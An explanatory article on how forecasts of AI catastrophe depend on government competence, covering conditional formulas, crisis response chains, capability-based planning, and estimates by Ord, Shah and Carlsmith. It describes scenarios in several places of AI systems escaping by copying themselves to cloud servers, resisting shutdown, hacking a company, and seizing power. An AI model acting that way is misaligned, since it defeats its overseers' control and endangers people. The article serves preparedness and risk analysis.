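# Government competence in forecasts of AI catastrophe

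## What government competence means in a forecast of AI catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability that, by some date, artificial intelligence will cause an event that kills very many people or permanently takes control from humanity. AI researchers, professional forecasters and policy institutes publish probabilities ranging from a small fraction of one percent to well over half. Most of the debate is about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and whether developers can make them behave as intended. But governments can sometimes keep a dangerous event from becoming a catastrophe. A health agency might trace an engineered outbreak in its first week, or a government might get the right data center switched off in time. How often such responses would work depends on government competence, so every forecast of catastrophe includes some assumption about it, usually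 unstated.

Suppose two forecasters both see a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its operators within ten years and start doing serious damage. One expects governments to contain nine such events in ten, and so forecasts a 1% chance of catastrophe. The other expects them to contain half, and so forecasts 5%. They agree about AI, and their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how often governments would contain such an event.

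Real forecasters disagree about more than government. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, brought together eleven skeptics of AI risk (mostly "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-range questions) and eleven people who were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that both camps expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worried. Yet the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. How adequately society would respond was one of four main points of difference. The camps also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop lethal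 goals and how hard it would be to kill everyone, so government explains only part of the gap, and nobody has measured how large a part. One worried participant, who lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model."

### Competence, capacity, will and authority

Government competence means how reliably a state's institutions carry out the tasks a crisis demands, given the will and the legal authority to act. It does not include whether leaders want the right things. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the same distinction in *What Is Governance?* (2013), where governance concerns how well officials carry out the wishes of those who direct them, whatever those wishes are. On this view, an authoritarian regime can be better governed than a democracy.

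State capacity is a state's general ability to carry out its decisions, and researchers usually measure it with indexes of staff, revenue and administrative quality. A state with high capacity can still fail at a particular task. Britain had the means to prepare for a pandemic and had identified roughly the right threat, since an influenza pandemic topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020. But its preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, and its response was ineffective, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Conversely, Fukuyama cites Judith Tendler's work on a poor, under-resourced state in northeastern Brazil that governed very well.

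Political will is leaders' willingness to use money and power, or risk their popularity, to address a risk. The United States showed in both World Wars that it could collect far more tax than it does in peacetime. The wars gave it a reason to use a capacity that it already had and that it kept afterward. A government can also have the will but lack the competence. For example, a president might order every copy of a dangerous model deleted when no agency knows where the copies are.

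Legal authority is the formal power to act, for instance to compel a company to hand over records or shut down a server. Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has required large AI developers to report serious incidents, among other duties. Mengesha and colleagues note that laws of this kind presuppose a recipient who can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. A government can pass such a law without having an agency able to do this. An agency can also lack the authority it needs. In one of their scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. An agency might spot the copy and know exactly how to stop it, but have no power to make the cloud company shut it down.

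Some scholars would reject this separation of will from capacity. In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) define political will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. They argue that the concept must include capacity, because otherwise an analyst would credit politicians with will for passing measures they know to be ineffective. That is a fair point if the aim is to explain why reforms succeed, but a forecaster has good reason to keep the two apart because they change at different speeds. One frightening incident can transform the will to act in a week, while recruiting and training the people needed to act takes years.

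Competence and will are separate inputs, but a forecaster should expect them to rise and fall together to some degree. A minister who knows that an agency cannot do a job may never ask it to. A UK government guidance note, *Understanding change as politics not political will*, warns practitioners against blaming inaction on "lack of political will" when constraints and missing capability may be the cause.

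### The routes to catastrophe

Which institutions matter depends on how the catastrophe happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of scientists, distinguishes malicious use of AI from malfunctions and classifies loss of control as a malfunction. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of threat: biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and concentration of power. War between states is a fifth class.

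In a biological attack, someone uses AI to help design or produce a pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes an international expert consensus that AI is reducing the expertise this requires. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and local health departments would have to detect the outbreak, the federal health department would have to distribute drugs and vaccines, and the FBI would look for the attacker.

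A catastrophic cyberattack would use AI to break into power grids, hospitals or banks on a scale defenders could not match. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the military's Cyber Command would have to respond, along with the private companies that run most of the networks.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Government responsibility is less settled for this route than for any other. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models, but neither is an emergency service. Shutting down a runaway system would probably fall to an improvised mix of security agencies and whoever can give orders to cloud companies.

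In a seizure of power, a small group, which may already be in office, uses AI to take over a state. Resistance would have to come from courts, legislatures, election officials, and soldiers and police who receive unlawful orders.

AI could lead to war by speeding up a military confrontation or misleading the people managing one. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes accidental weapons exchanges caused by AI in command systems among its possible catastrophes. Defense and foreign ministries, intelligence services and heads of government on at least two sides would have to prevent such a war.

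Forecasters also need to say how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, because published thresholds differ enormously. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of forecasts by biologists, biosecurity experts and generalists, used an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. A response that holds an outbreak to half a million deaths would count as preventing a catastrophe under the first definition but not the last.

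CNAS defines a catastrophic event as one that demands the highest levels of state response and whose effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. Under that definition, the same outbreak could be a catastrophe in one country and a lesser disaster in another that handles it better. Because the definition already takes competence into account, a forecaster who then adjusts the forecast for competence counts it twice.

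### Conditional forecasts and the basic formula

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event assuming that something else is true. In the biorisk study, for example, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

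To bring government in, the forecaster divides competence into levels, gives each a probability, and estimates the risk of catastrophe at each. Total risk is then the sum, over the levels, of the probability of that level times the risk given that level. With $X$ for the catastrophe and $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for the levels:

$$P(X) = \sum_i P(C_i)\,P(X \mid C_i)$$

The levels must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues give figures that show the arithmetic for a worried forecaster who puts the overall risk at 25%. This forecaster gives an unspecified event a 20% chance of happening, and puts the risk at 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%. If the event were "governments turn out to be competent", this would be a complete, if crude, model of the kind a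 forecaster needs.

The formula also separates two disagreements that people tend to run together. Take three imaginary forecasters who use just two levels, strong and weak:

| Forecaster | Chance that competence is strong | Risk if strong | Risk if weak | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 20% | 16.4% |
| C | 80% | 18% | 20% | 18.4% |

A and B agree about what competence would achieve but disagree about whether governments have it, so evidence about governments could bring their forecasts closer. C rates governments as highly as A does but still forecasts the highest risk, because C believes that competence hardly helps. C might expect a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for even an excellent agency to react. Even a lot of evidence that health departments perform well would not change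 C's forecast much.

A's 2% also depends on the unstated assumption that leaders would use the competence they have. Suppose there is only an even chance that they would have both the will and the authority to do so, and that the risk is 20% if they do not act. A's risk under strong competence is then the average of 2% and 20%, or 11%, and the total risk rises from 5.6% to 12.8%.

Few published forecasts condition on competence. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, conditions on will instead, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% to 75% depending on how much will there is to prevent one. Saeri and colleagues come closer. They asked 272 experts to judge the chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, first under business as usual and then assuming that organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average estimate fell from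 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for power centralization. Those drops combine the effects of company and government efforts, and don't separate making an effort from carrying it out well, so they don't measure the value of a competent government. The study also kept its description of the efforts deliberately brief, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

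The risk given strong government competence is the risk in a world where governments turn out to be competent. Such a world may also differ in other ways. It may be more peaceful, for example, with less of a race between AI developers. That is fine for a forecast, but it makes this the wrong number for estimating how much risk a bigger budget for one agency would remove, because the budget would not also make the world more peaceful.

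### Why one national score is too coarse

For AI risk, the score that matters in the formula is the one for whichever body would have to respond. A country's score on an index of government quality is easier to look up, but Fukuyama's main complaint is that such scores average over things that have little to do with one another. In 2010 the World Bank's governance indicators put China in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness. Fukuyama asked what such a figure could mean when many local governments had huge problems and national economic management had been, in his estimation, "nothing short of miraculous". An aggregate score would also miss the well-known "islands of excellence" among Brazil's agencies.

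Competence also varies by task. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios, asking among other things whether a generically competent government could use each one without special preparation. For biological and cyber crises, it could use several of them, because existing institutions already do similar work. The results were worse for loss of control and concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that was competent on average could still fail completely if it lacked one. The study was a small pilot in which the researchers did the rating themselves, and actual governments may fall well short of the generic one it assumed. The difference between crisis types is still plausible, because public health agencies have fought many outbreaks,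 while no government has yet had to stop a runaway AI.

A government that scores higher on a single measure of competence may even be at greater risk of a seizure of power. If the people seizing power already run the government, efficient security services make them more likely to succeed, while competent courts and election officials make them less likely to. Fukuyama concedes a version of this problem when he doubts that ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards are a sign of good government.

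It also matters which government is competent. Mengesha and colleagues observe that cutting off computing power is easier for the state where the computers are, so a well-run country with no large data centers may be able to do little in a loss-of-control crisis. CNAS, an American security think tank, judged in 2024 that AI catastrophes were disproportionately likely to originate in China, citing the Communist Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. Readers may discount an American think tank's view of China somewhat, but if the judgment is even partly right, an American forecaster who considers only American agencies is leaving out an important government.

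Competence also changes over time. Fukuyama notes that central banks across the developing world were far better run in the early 21st century than before the debt crises of the 1980s, in part because their staff were much more professional. Preparations can also become outdated. In the mid-2000s, the US government built a national list of target capabilities around 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and those scenarios still shaped the list long after the threats had changed. A forecast for 2030 therefore needs an estimate of competence in 2030, for which a score from 2026 is only a starting point.

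In practice, a forecaster has to run the formula separately for each route, with competence levels that describe the relevant bodies in the relevant countries and years. Adding the results gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the true figure is lower to the extent that the catastrophes would occur together. A single chain of events can involve more than one route, as when a runaway AI system carries out a cyberattack, and the same weak government may fail on several routes at once. Saeri and colleagues warn that their own figures do not simply add up. Experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but they were not asked for the chance that at least one would happen.

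## Listing what a government would have to do in an AI crisis

Forecasters can more easily put a probability on whether particular officials could do a particular job in time than on whether a government is competent. For example, they could ask whether officials could get a cloud company to switch off a customer's servers within six hours. Laws, budgets, staffing and past performance all bear on that question.

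In an AI crisis, a government has to notice that something is wrong, interpret the evidence, decide what to do, act, and learn from what happened. These jobs form a response chain, which researchers divide in slightly different ways. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study focused on the US federal government, divides it into detection, escalation and response. Escalation means that an official recognizes a warning as serious and gets it to someone senior, which takes different skills from receiving the warning.

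### A runaway AI system

If a company's unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud servers, the company's engineers or the cloud provider would probably notice first, because they hold the logs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, describes a structural problem in which the bodies that oversee AI often cannot detect such an event, while the companies with the most informative signals have no obligation, and sometimes no incentive, to share them. The claim about obligation is too strong for large developers, which now have to report serious incidents in California and the European Union. But a company can report only what it has recognized, and a report that arrives after a week may be useless.

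Companies also have reasons to stay quiet. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, describes the criticism Anthropic received after disclosing that one of its models often tried in tests to report users' serious misconduct to police or journalists. Rival models sometimes did the same, but their makers had not announced it. One leading developer reportedly received legal advice not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because helping might expose the company to liability and regulation.

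If the company says nothing, the government may depend on a worried employee to report the danger. In their 2024 loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues described employees who were worried but didn't know whom to call. They also thought it plausible that a junior official who received a warning would not know where to send it, or that a senior one would dismiss it. They proposed a hotline with staff trained to recognize an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

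Someone then has to work out whether the alert was caused by a runaway model, a human hacker or an ordinary software fault. In the United States the obvious body to do this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which received only $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025. Its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for 2026. Egan and colleagues estimated that the American center needed $59.2 million a year, enough for a staff of 100.

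Most of the people who could diagnose such an incident work outside government, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews with officials and outside experts. Hiring them routinely takes three to six months, even through expedited routes. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Many of the best specialists are not US citizens and cannot get a clearance. One program lets agencies borrow outside staff and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the experts.

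These delays matter less if the developer cooperates, because its engineers can brief officials the same day, but more if officials have reason to doubt the company's account. Even an honest company can be wrong, as Microsoft was when it published an incorrect explanation of what caused the 2023 breach of its cloud by Chinese hackers.

Better staffing would not settle every dispute about the evidence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. It also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

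Without a threshold, officials would have to decide during the crisis whether it is bad enough to justify shutting down services that millions of people use. In the United States, that decision would probably reach the president. In RAND exercises on a related scenario, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Frazier (2026) points out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a real shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

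Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of a dangerous system, secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. Even that may be too slow, as Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting in ways nobody intended, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading in a falling stock market. If a system deliberately resists control, however, he wants people to authorize each step, because the system would adapt to the response and because the strongest measures, such as shutting down power grids, could themselves kill people. The speed of human decisions therefore matters most when a system is resisting control.

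Cloud companies might well switch off the servers voluntarily, but if one refused, the government would need the legal power to compel it. Egan and colleagues list existing emergency powers that could speed up action on AI threats, but at least two of them would fit this case poorly. The cybersecurity agency CISA can issue directives that take effect within hours or days, and in 2024 it had federal agencies disconnect vulnerable networking software within two days. But its directives bind only civilian agencies and the companies that run systems for them. The main law on economic emergencies applies to threats that come largely from abroad, so it would be poorly suited to an American model on American servers.

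In July 2026, after an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, members of Congress from both parties backed an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make top AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use, as Stan (2026) reports in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. Senate negotiators separately sought a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). When Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed three California and federal proposals on November 23, 2026, none had become law. All these proposals concern legal authority, not competence. Even with that authority, a developer's switch might not reach copies on other companies' servers, and an American order might have no effect on servers in another country.

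Gruetzemacher adds a step after containment in which responders make sure they have eliminated the threat before they restore services, because otherwise the crisis could start again.

The nearest American model for the learning step is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Microsoft break-in and blamed the company's inadequate security culture. The board's members were part-time, it had no power to demand documents, and it completed only three major investigations. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues called for a full-time AI equivalent that could compel companies to disclose information.

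### An AI-aided biological attack

LawAI also describes an attacker who gets around a commercial model's safeguards, uses the model to help create a new pathogen, and releases the pathogen. In this scenario, doctors and local health departments would notice the outbreak first, and could do so without knowing that AI was involved.

Interpretation then involves two jobs with different deadlines. Public health laboratories have to identify the pathogen quickly, because treatment and quarantine depend on it. Investigators and AI specialists have to establish whether a model helped and, if so, which one. This work can take longer without holding up the medical response, although delay gives the attacker, or an imitator, time to use the same model again. The second job may also be harder. LawAI's interviewees described people with deep expertise in both AI and another relevant field as exceedingly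 rare, and one said that those with expertise in both AI and biology were leaving government.

Officials would have laws and precedents to work from. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency, and in March 2020 Congress negotiated and passed the CARES Act, its main COVID-19 relief law, in just over a week. Officials would also need less from computing companies. The developer could close the attacker's account and repair the safeguards, probably within days. If the developer had published the model's weights, nobody could recall them. For that case, Wasil and colleagues recommended focusing on prevention before release.

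Officials usually have days or weeks between decisions in an outbreak, but they might have only hours with a runaway AI system. If a health department loses three days at one step, more people will probably die, but the department can still limit the epidemic. Its hardest jobs would be finding the first cases and producing enough vaccine, and better AI expertise would help little with either.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

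Two incidents are too few to show which jobs recur across many possible crises. To find those jobs, Mengesha and colleagues borrowed capability-based planning from defense and homeland security. Planners who use this method collect a wide range of crises, without trying to guess which is most likely. They then work out what each would require and look for abilities that would be useful in many of them or essential in the worst.

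The list contains 65 capabilities, each pairing a function with a target. For example, the function "contain" and the target "deployment" together describe the ability to cut off an AI system that is already in use. The pairs distinguish abilities that a broad term like "crisis response" groups together, since a government might be able to contain a deployed system but not the computing power behind it.

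The researchers chose scenarios for variety, not likelihood. For each type of crisis, they picked three features with two possible values each. This gave eight combinations, and they looked for a scenario to fit each one. When several scenarios fit, they chose the most severe. The resulting library has just under 30 scenarios.

| Type of crisis | What varies between scenarios | Preparation gap |
|---|---|---|
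| Loss of control | Concentrated or widespread access; tangible or intangible harm; whether AI has begun improving itself | 62% |
| Concentration of power | Intended or not; authorized or not; AI acts alone or with human approval | 57% |
| Biological | Intended or not; authorized or not; concentrated or widespread access | 38% |
| Cyber | Intended or not; concentrated or widespread access; AI acts alone or with human approval | 36% |

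For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores effectiveness and harmful side effects, each on a three-point scale. The preparation gap in the table is how often a crisis required a capability that a government could not improvise in time.

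Keeping the answers separate lets governments with different priorities use the same ratings. A cautious government might want a capability only if it is needed, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. Acting jointly with other countries and getting institutions moving ranked near the top by that rule. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Getting institutions moving then qualified in 4% of scenarios, so coordination seems to help in almost all scenarios but is rarely decisive. Cutting off a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

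All but one of the rated capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. Few were indispensable in the biological scenarios, unlike in the loss-of-control scenarios that needed 12 of the 13 at once. If that is right, a forecaster of loss of control should start with the task the government is worst at, while the record of existing agencies is a better guide for biological and cyber crises.

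The researchers say they do not hold these findings strongly. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and had to guess about actions no state has taken. They also rated each capability as if the others it depends on were missing, which probably makes improvisation look harder than it would be. On the other hand, the count of 12 indispensable capabilities is a minimum, since some of the 52 unrated ones could be indispensable too. Scenarios within one type of crisis differed about as much as the types did from each other, so even "loss of control" is too broad a category for a single competence score. One power-concentration scenario, about winning a race to build human-level AI, had no indispensable capability. The researchers suggest that their list may have missed something, or that emergency response is the wrong tool for that problem.

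The RAND, CNAS and LawAI studies support the pilot's pessimism about loss of control, but they are not independent tests of it. Several of the researchers read and cite one another, and people who look for gaps in order to recommend remedies will usually find some. A gap also does not show that a response would fail. Governments have improvised before, and the United States had made some preparations by 2025. Egan and colleagues report that CISA had run two AI crisis exercises and used them to write a guide to sharing information. Government testers had also helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their safeguards.

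China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not mention AI. The Chinese plan is good evidence that officials have thought about the problem, but much weaker evidence that they could handle it.

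### When competence raises the risk

A government may build the dangerous system itself. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a forecasting workshop that the think tank IAPS held on this possibility. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy looked at how earlier technologies, including the computer and the atomic bomb, were developed. They then estimated the chance that a US government-led project would be the first to build and acquire a very advanced kind of AI, assuming it first appeared in the United States by 2035.

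The eleven participants' average estimate was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The most likely arrangement was a government-led consortium, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. A government laboratory and a nationalized company each got 4%, and legally compelling a private company got 3%. If there were such a project, participants put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it at 46% on average. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project. With so few participants and such wide intervals, these figures are mainly a reason for a forecaster not to assume that the developer will be a private company.

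A government that develops the AI itself might notice trouble sooner, and it could order its own laboratory to stop without a new law. But the people who raise the alarm would be reporting on their own superiors, and secrecy could keep the evidence from anyone outside the project. In one LawAI scenario, an espionage system built by US intelligence agencies escapes during a test, and reports from commercial cloud companies suggest that it has reached the open internet. The specialists who respond have to help those companies defend themselves against a classified program.

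Some kinds of competence could make such a project more dangerous. A state that is good at building power plants, recruiting engineers and clearing legal obstacles could develop powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. Wasil and colleagues thought the United States would probably nationalize AI development in a loss-of-control emergency, and warned that a race with China could then leave scientists too little time. They also warned that a rival might go to war over an American system that threatened its nuclear deterrent. Secrecy that protects a model from theft can also hide an accident or a plot. A well-run state project would also give a stronger system to any faction inside the government that wanted to seize power.

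A government with shutdown teams competent enough to disconnect whole networks in an hour can also use them on a false alarm or to silence its opponents. Speed makes a mistaken shutdown more likely to succeed, as well as a necessary one, so officials' judgment has to improve along with their ability to act.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% under a weak government, whoever builds the AI. Under a competent government, the forecaster puts it at 4% if a private company builds the AI and 12% if the state does. With a 34% chance of a state project, the risk under a competent government is 0.66 × 4% + 0.34 × 12%, or about 6.7%. Across the workshop's interval for that chance, the risk ranges from 4.9% to 8.9%, and at the high end competence hardly reduces it. A competent government may also be more likely to start a state project, in which case 34% would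 be too low for this calculation.

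## Finding the assumption about government in a published forecast

Most people who forecast an AI catastrophe publish a single number. Readers have to use the wording, the method and sometimes a later interview to work out what the forecaster assumed about government.

A forecast's wording may show what it assumes about future government policy. Some forecasters assume that governments will keep their present policies. Others predict how governments will respond as the danger grows, and include that response in their number. Scenario writers often do neither, and describe governments making particular decisions without saying how likely those decisions are. A reader who expects governments to improve should lower a 10% forecast of catastrophe that assumes present policy. If the 10% already includes the improvement, lowering it would count the improvement twice.

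A forecaster may also have combined competence, political will and available time into one probability. Two forecasters could each give governments a 30% chance of containing a runaway AI for different reasons. The first gives the responsible agency a 90% chance of success if it gets the order in time, but sees only a 50% chance that leaders would give the order and a 67% chance that there would be enough time. The second is sure that leaders would give the order and that there would be enough time, but gives the agency a 70% chance of failing. If the agency became flawless, the first forecaster's estimate would rise only to about 33%, while the second's would rise to 100%.

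### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, over the next hundred years. He counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so the figure includes futures in which people survive under the control of AI. He wrote that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

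Ord gave figures with and without that response in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, but they cover all existential risks, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. He put the total at about one in three if the world kept mostly ignoring these risks, and at one in six with the response he expected. He thought an excellent response could remove nearly all of the risk.

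The expected response removes about 17 percentage points from the total risk, but Ord did not divide them among the individual risks. If all 17 came from AI, the AI figure without a response would be about 27%, and if none did, it would stay at 10%. Neither extreme is likely, because Ord named AI and engineered pandemics as the two dangers people would probably start to take seriously. Doubling the AI figure to 20%, in proportion to the total, is a reasonable guess, but Ord did not give that estimate himself.

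Ord's "business as usual" also means the level of effort in 2020. Since then, 28 countries and the European Union have signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the United States and Britain have set up institutes to test models. These steps are part of the response Ord predicted, so a reader who lowers Ord's one-in-ten estimate because of the institutes is probably counting them twice.

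He described the response as humanity's, without assigning it to particular governments. He expected it because near misses would alarm people and the arguments, if presented well, would persuade them. Those are reasons to expect political will more than competence.

The AI figure is the product of two others, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Governments could lower the 50% by enforcing a ban and the 20% by responding well to an emergency, though the 20% also depends on how hard it is to align AI. Ord defended the 20% mainly by pointing out that the people working on alignment were finding it extremely hard. He also worried that developers who thought the risk was small would go ahead while more cautious ones held back. Stopping them would be a job for governments, but the calculation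 includes no separate probability that governments would do it.

Four years later, in a February 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of his figures had moved far. On AI, he thought that racing between the largest technology companies had made things worse and that governance had improved. He listed export controls, an executive order, summits and new institutes, which are mostly evidence of governments' will to act. His evidence about their competence, from the pandemic, was less encouraging. He had held the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in very high regard, and thought they had not lived up to it. A forecaster who accepted both points might raise the estimate of will, lower the estimate of competence, and end up with the same overall estimate.

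Ord's date has also changed since then. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world, was 2038. An even chance by 2038 implies a better than even chance by the end of the century, so the 50% in the old calculation now looks too low. If it were 80% and the other factor were still 20%, the product would be 16%. The 20% has probably changed too, however. Governments now have less time than Ord once expected, but he also thinks an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence is more plausible than most people assume.

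Ord pointed out that the middle or late 2030s are many administrations away, so nobody can know which party would be in power in Washington, or whether America would still be an ally of Europe. A forecast of catastrophe in 2028 is partly a forecast about officials in office today, but an assessment of the current administration is much weaker evidence about 2038.

### Shah's figures with and without extra effort

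Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, estimated the risk both with and without action by "longtermists", people who give great weight to the effects of today's choices on the far future. Ord did not give both estimates. In online comments comparing his view with Ord's, Shah put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in ten if longtermists took no action, and at one in twenty supposing that their efforts would halve it. He guessed one in 25 or one in 30 with surprisingly large efforts beyond that. He called the one in twenty "very made up", and the figures exclude misuse of AI and wars that AI makes more likely.

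The gap between these figures does not measure the value of government competence, so they are not the weak-response and strong-response figures the formula needs. They differ in whether longtermists act, and longtermists are only one of the groups that might respond. Shah expected many other people to raise concerns about any decision as important as building powerful AI, and to be cautious about it on the whole. Both figures include the effect of that caution. A government might respond very well even in the world where longtermists do nothing.

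Shah then raised both estimates because he was pessimistic about worlds where AI improves in a sudden jump. He added about five percentage points to the risk without longtermist action and about four to the risk with it, bringing them to roughly 15% and 9%. Longtermist action removed half the risk in his original estimates and 40% in the revised ones. The figures are so rough that this difference is only a hint, but it fits the idea that longtermist action helps less when there is less time for it.

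Shah's more recent views separate technical work from government more clearly. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument had convinced him to expect it by default. He thought that AI systems able to speed up AI development would also speed up safety research, so safety could largely keep pace. He was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills, and he doubted that people who work on it would want to use AI to go faster. However, he expected years, not months, between the first automated AI researchers and a full intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. A reader who knew only that Shah was optimistic about alignment could easily assume that he was also optimistic about government.

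### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the risk into six steps in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimated the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied the probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had superforecasters review the steps. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) lists their median forecasts alongside his own.

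| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents that understand their strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: misaligned systems seek power and cause at least $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
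| Disempowerment: the problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

Correction by society enters mainly at the fifth premise, which concerns whether anyone stops AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put the chance that someone does at 60%, and the superforecasters put it at 95%. Government can also matter one step earlier, if regulators keep a dangerous system off the market or shut it down while the damage is still small.

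The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology. If he had adopted their figures for the first three premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have doubled to about 10%. If he had adopted only their 5% for disempowerment, his total would have fallen to about 0.6%. They also disagreed with him about the last premise, that losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of philosophy. A forecaster who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe can leave that premise out, which makes Carlsmith's total 5.4% and the superforecasters' 0.5%.

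The superforecasters' 95% includes cases where catastrophe is avoided without government help, so it shouldn't be read as confidence in governments. Companies might switch off their own systems, other AI systems might help with the defense, or the misaligned AI might not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. To learn how much of the 95% depends on government, someone would have to ask the same forecasters for their figure assuming that governments did nothing useful.

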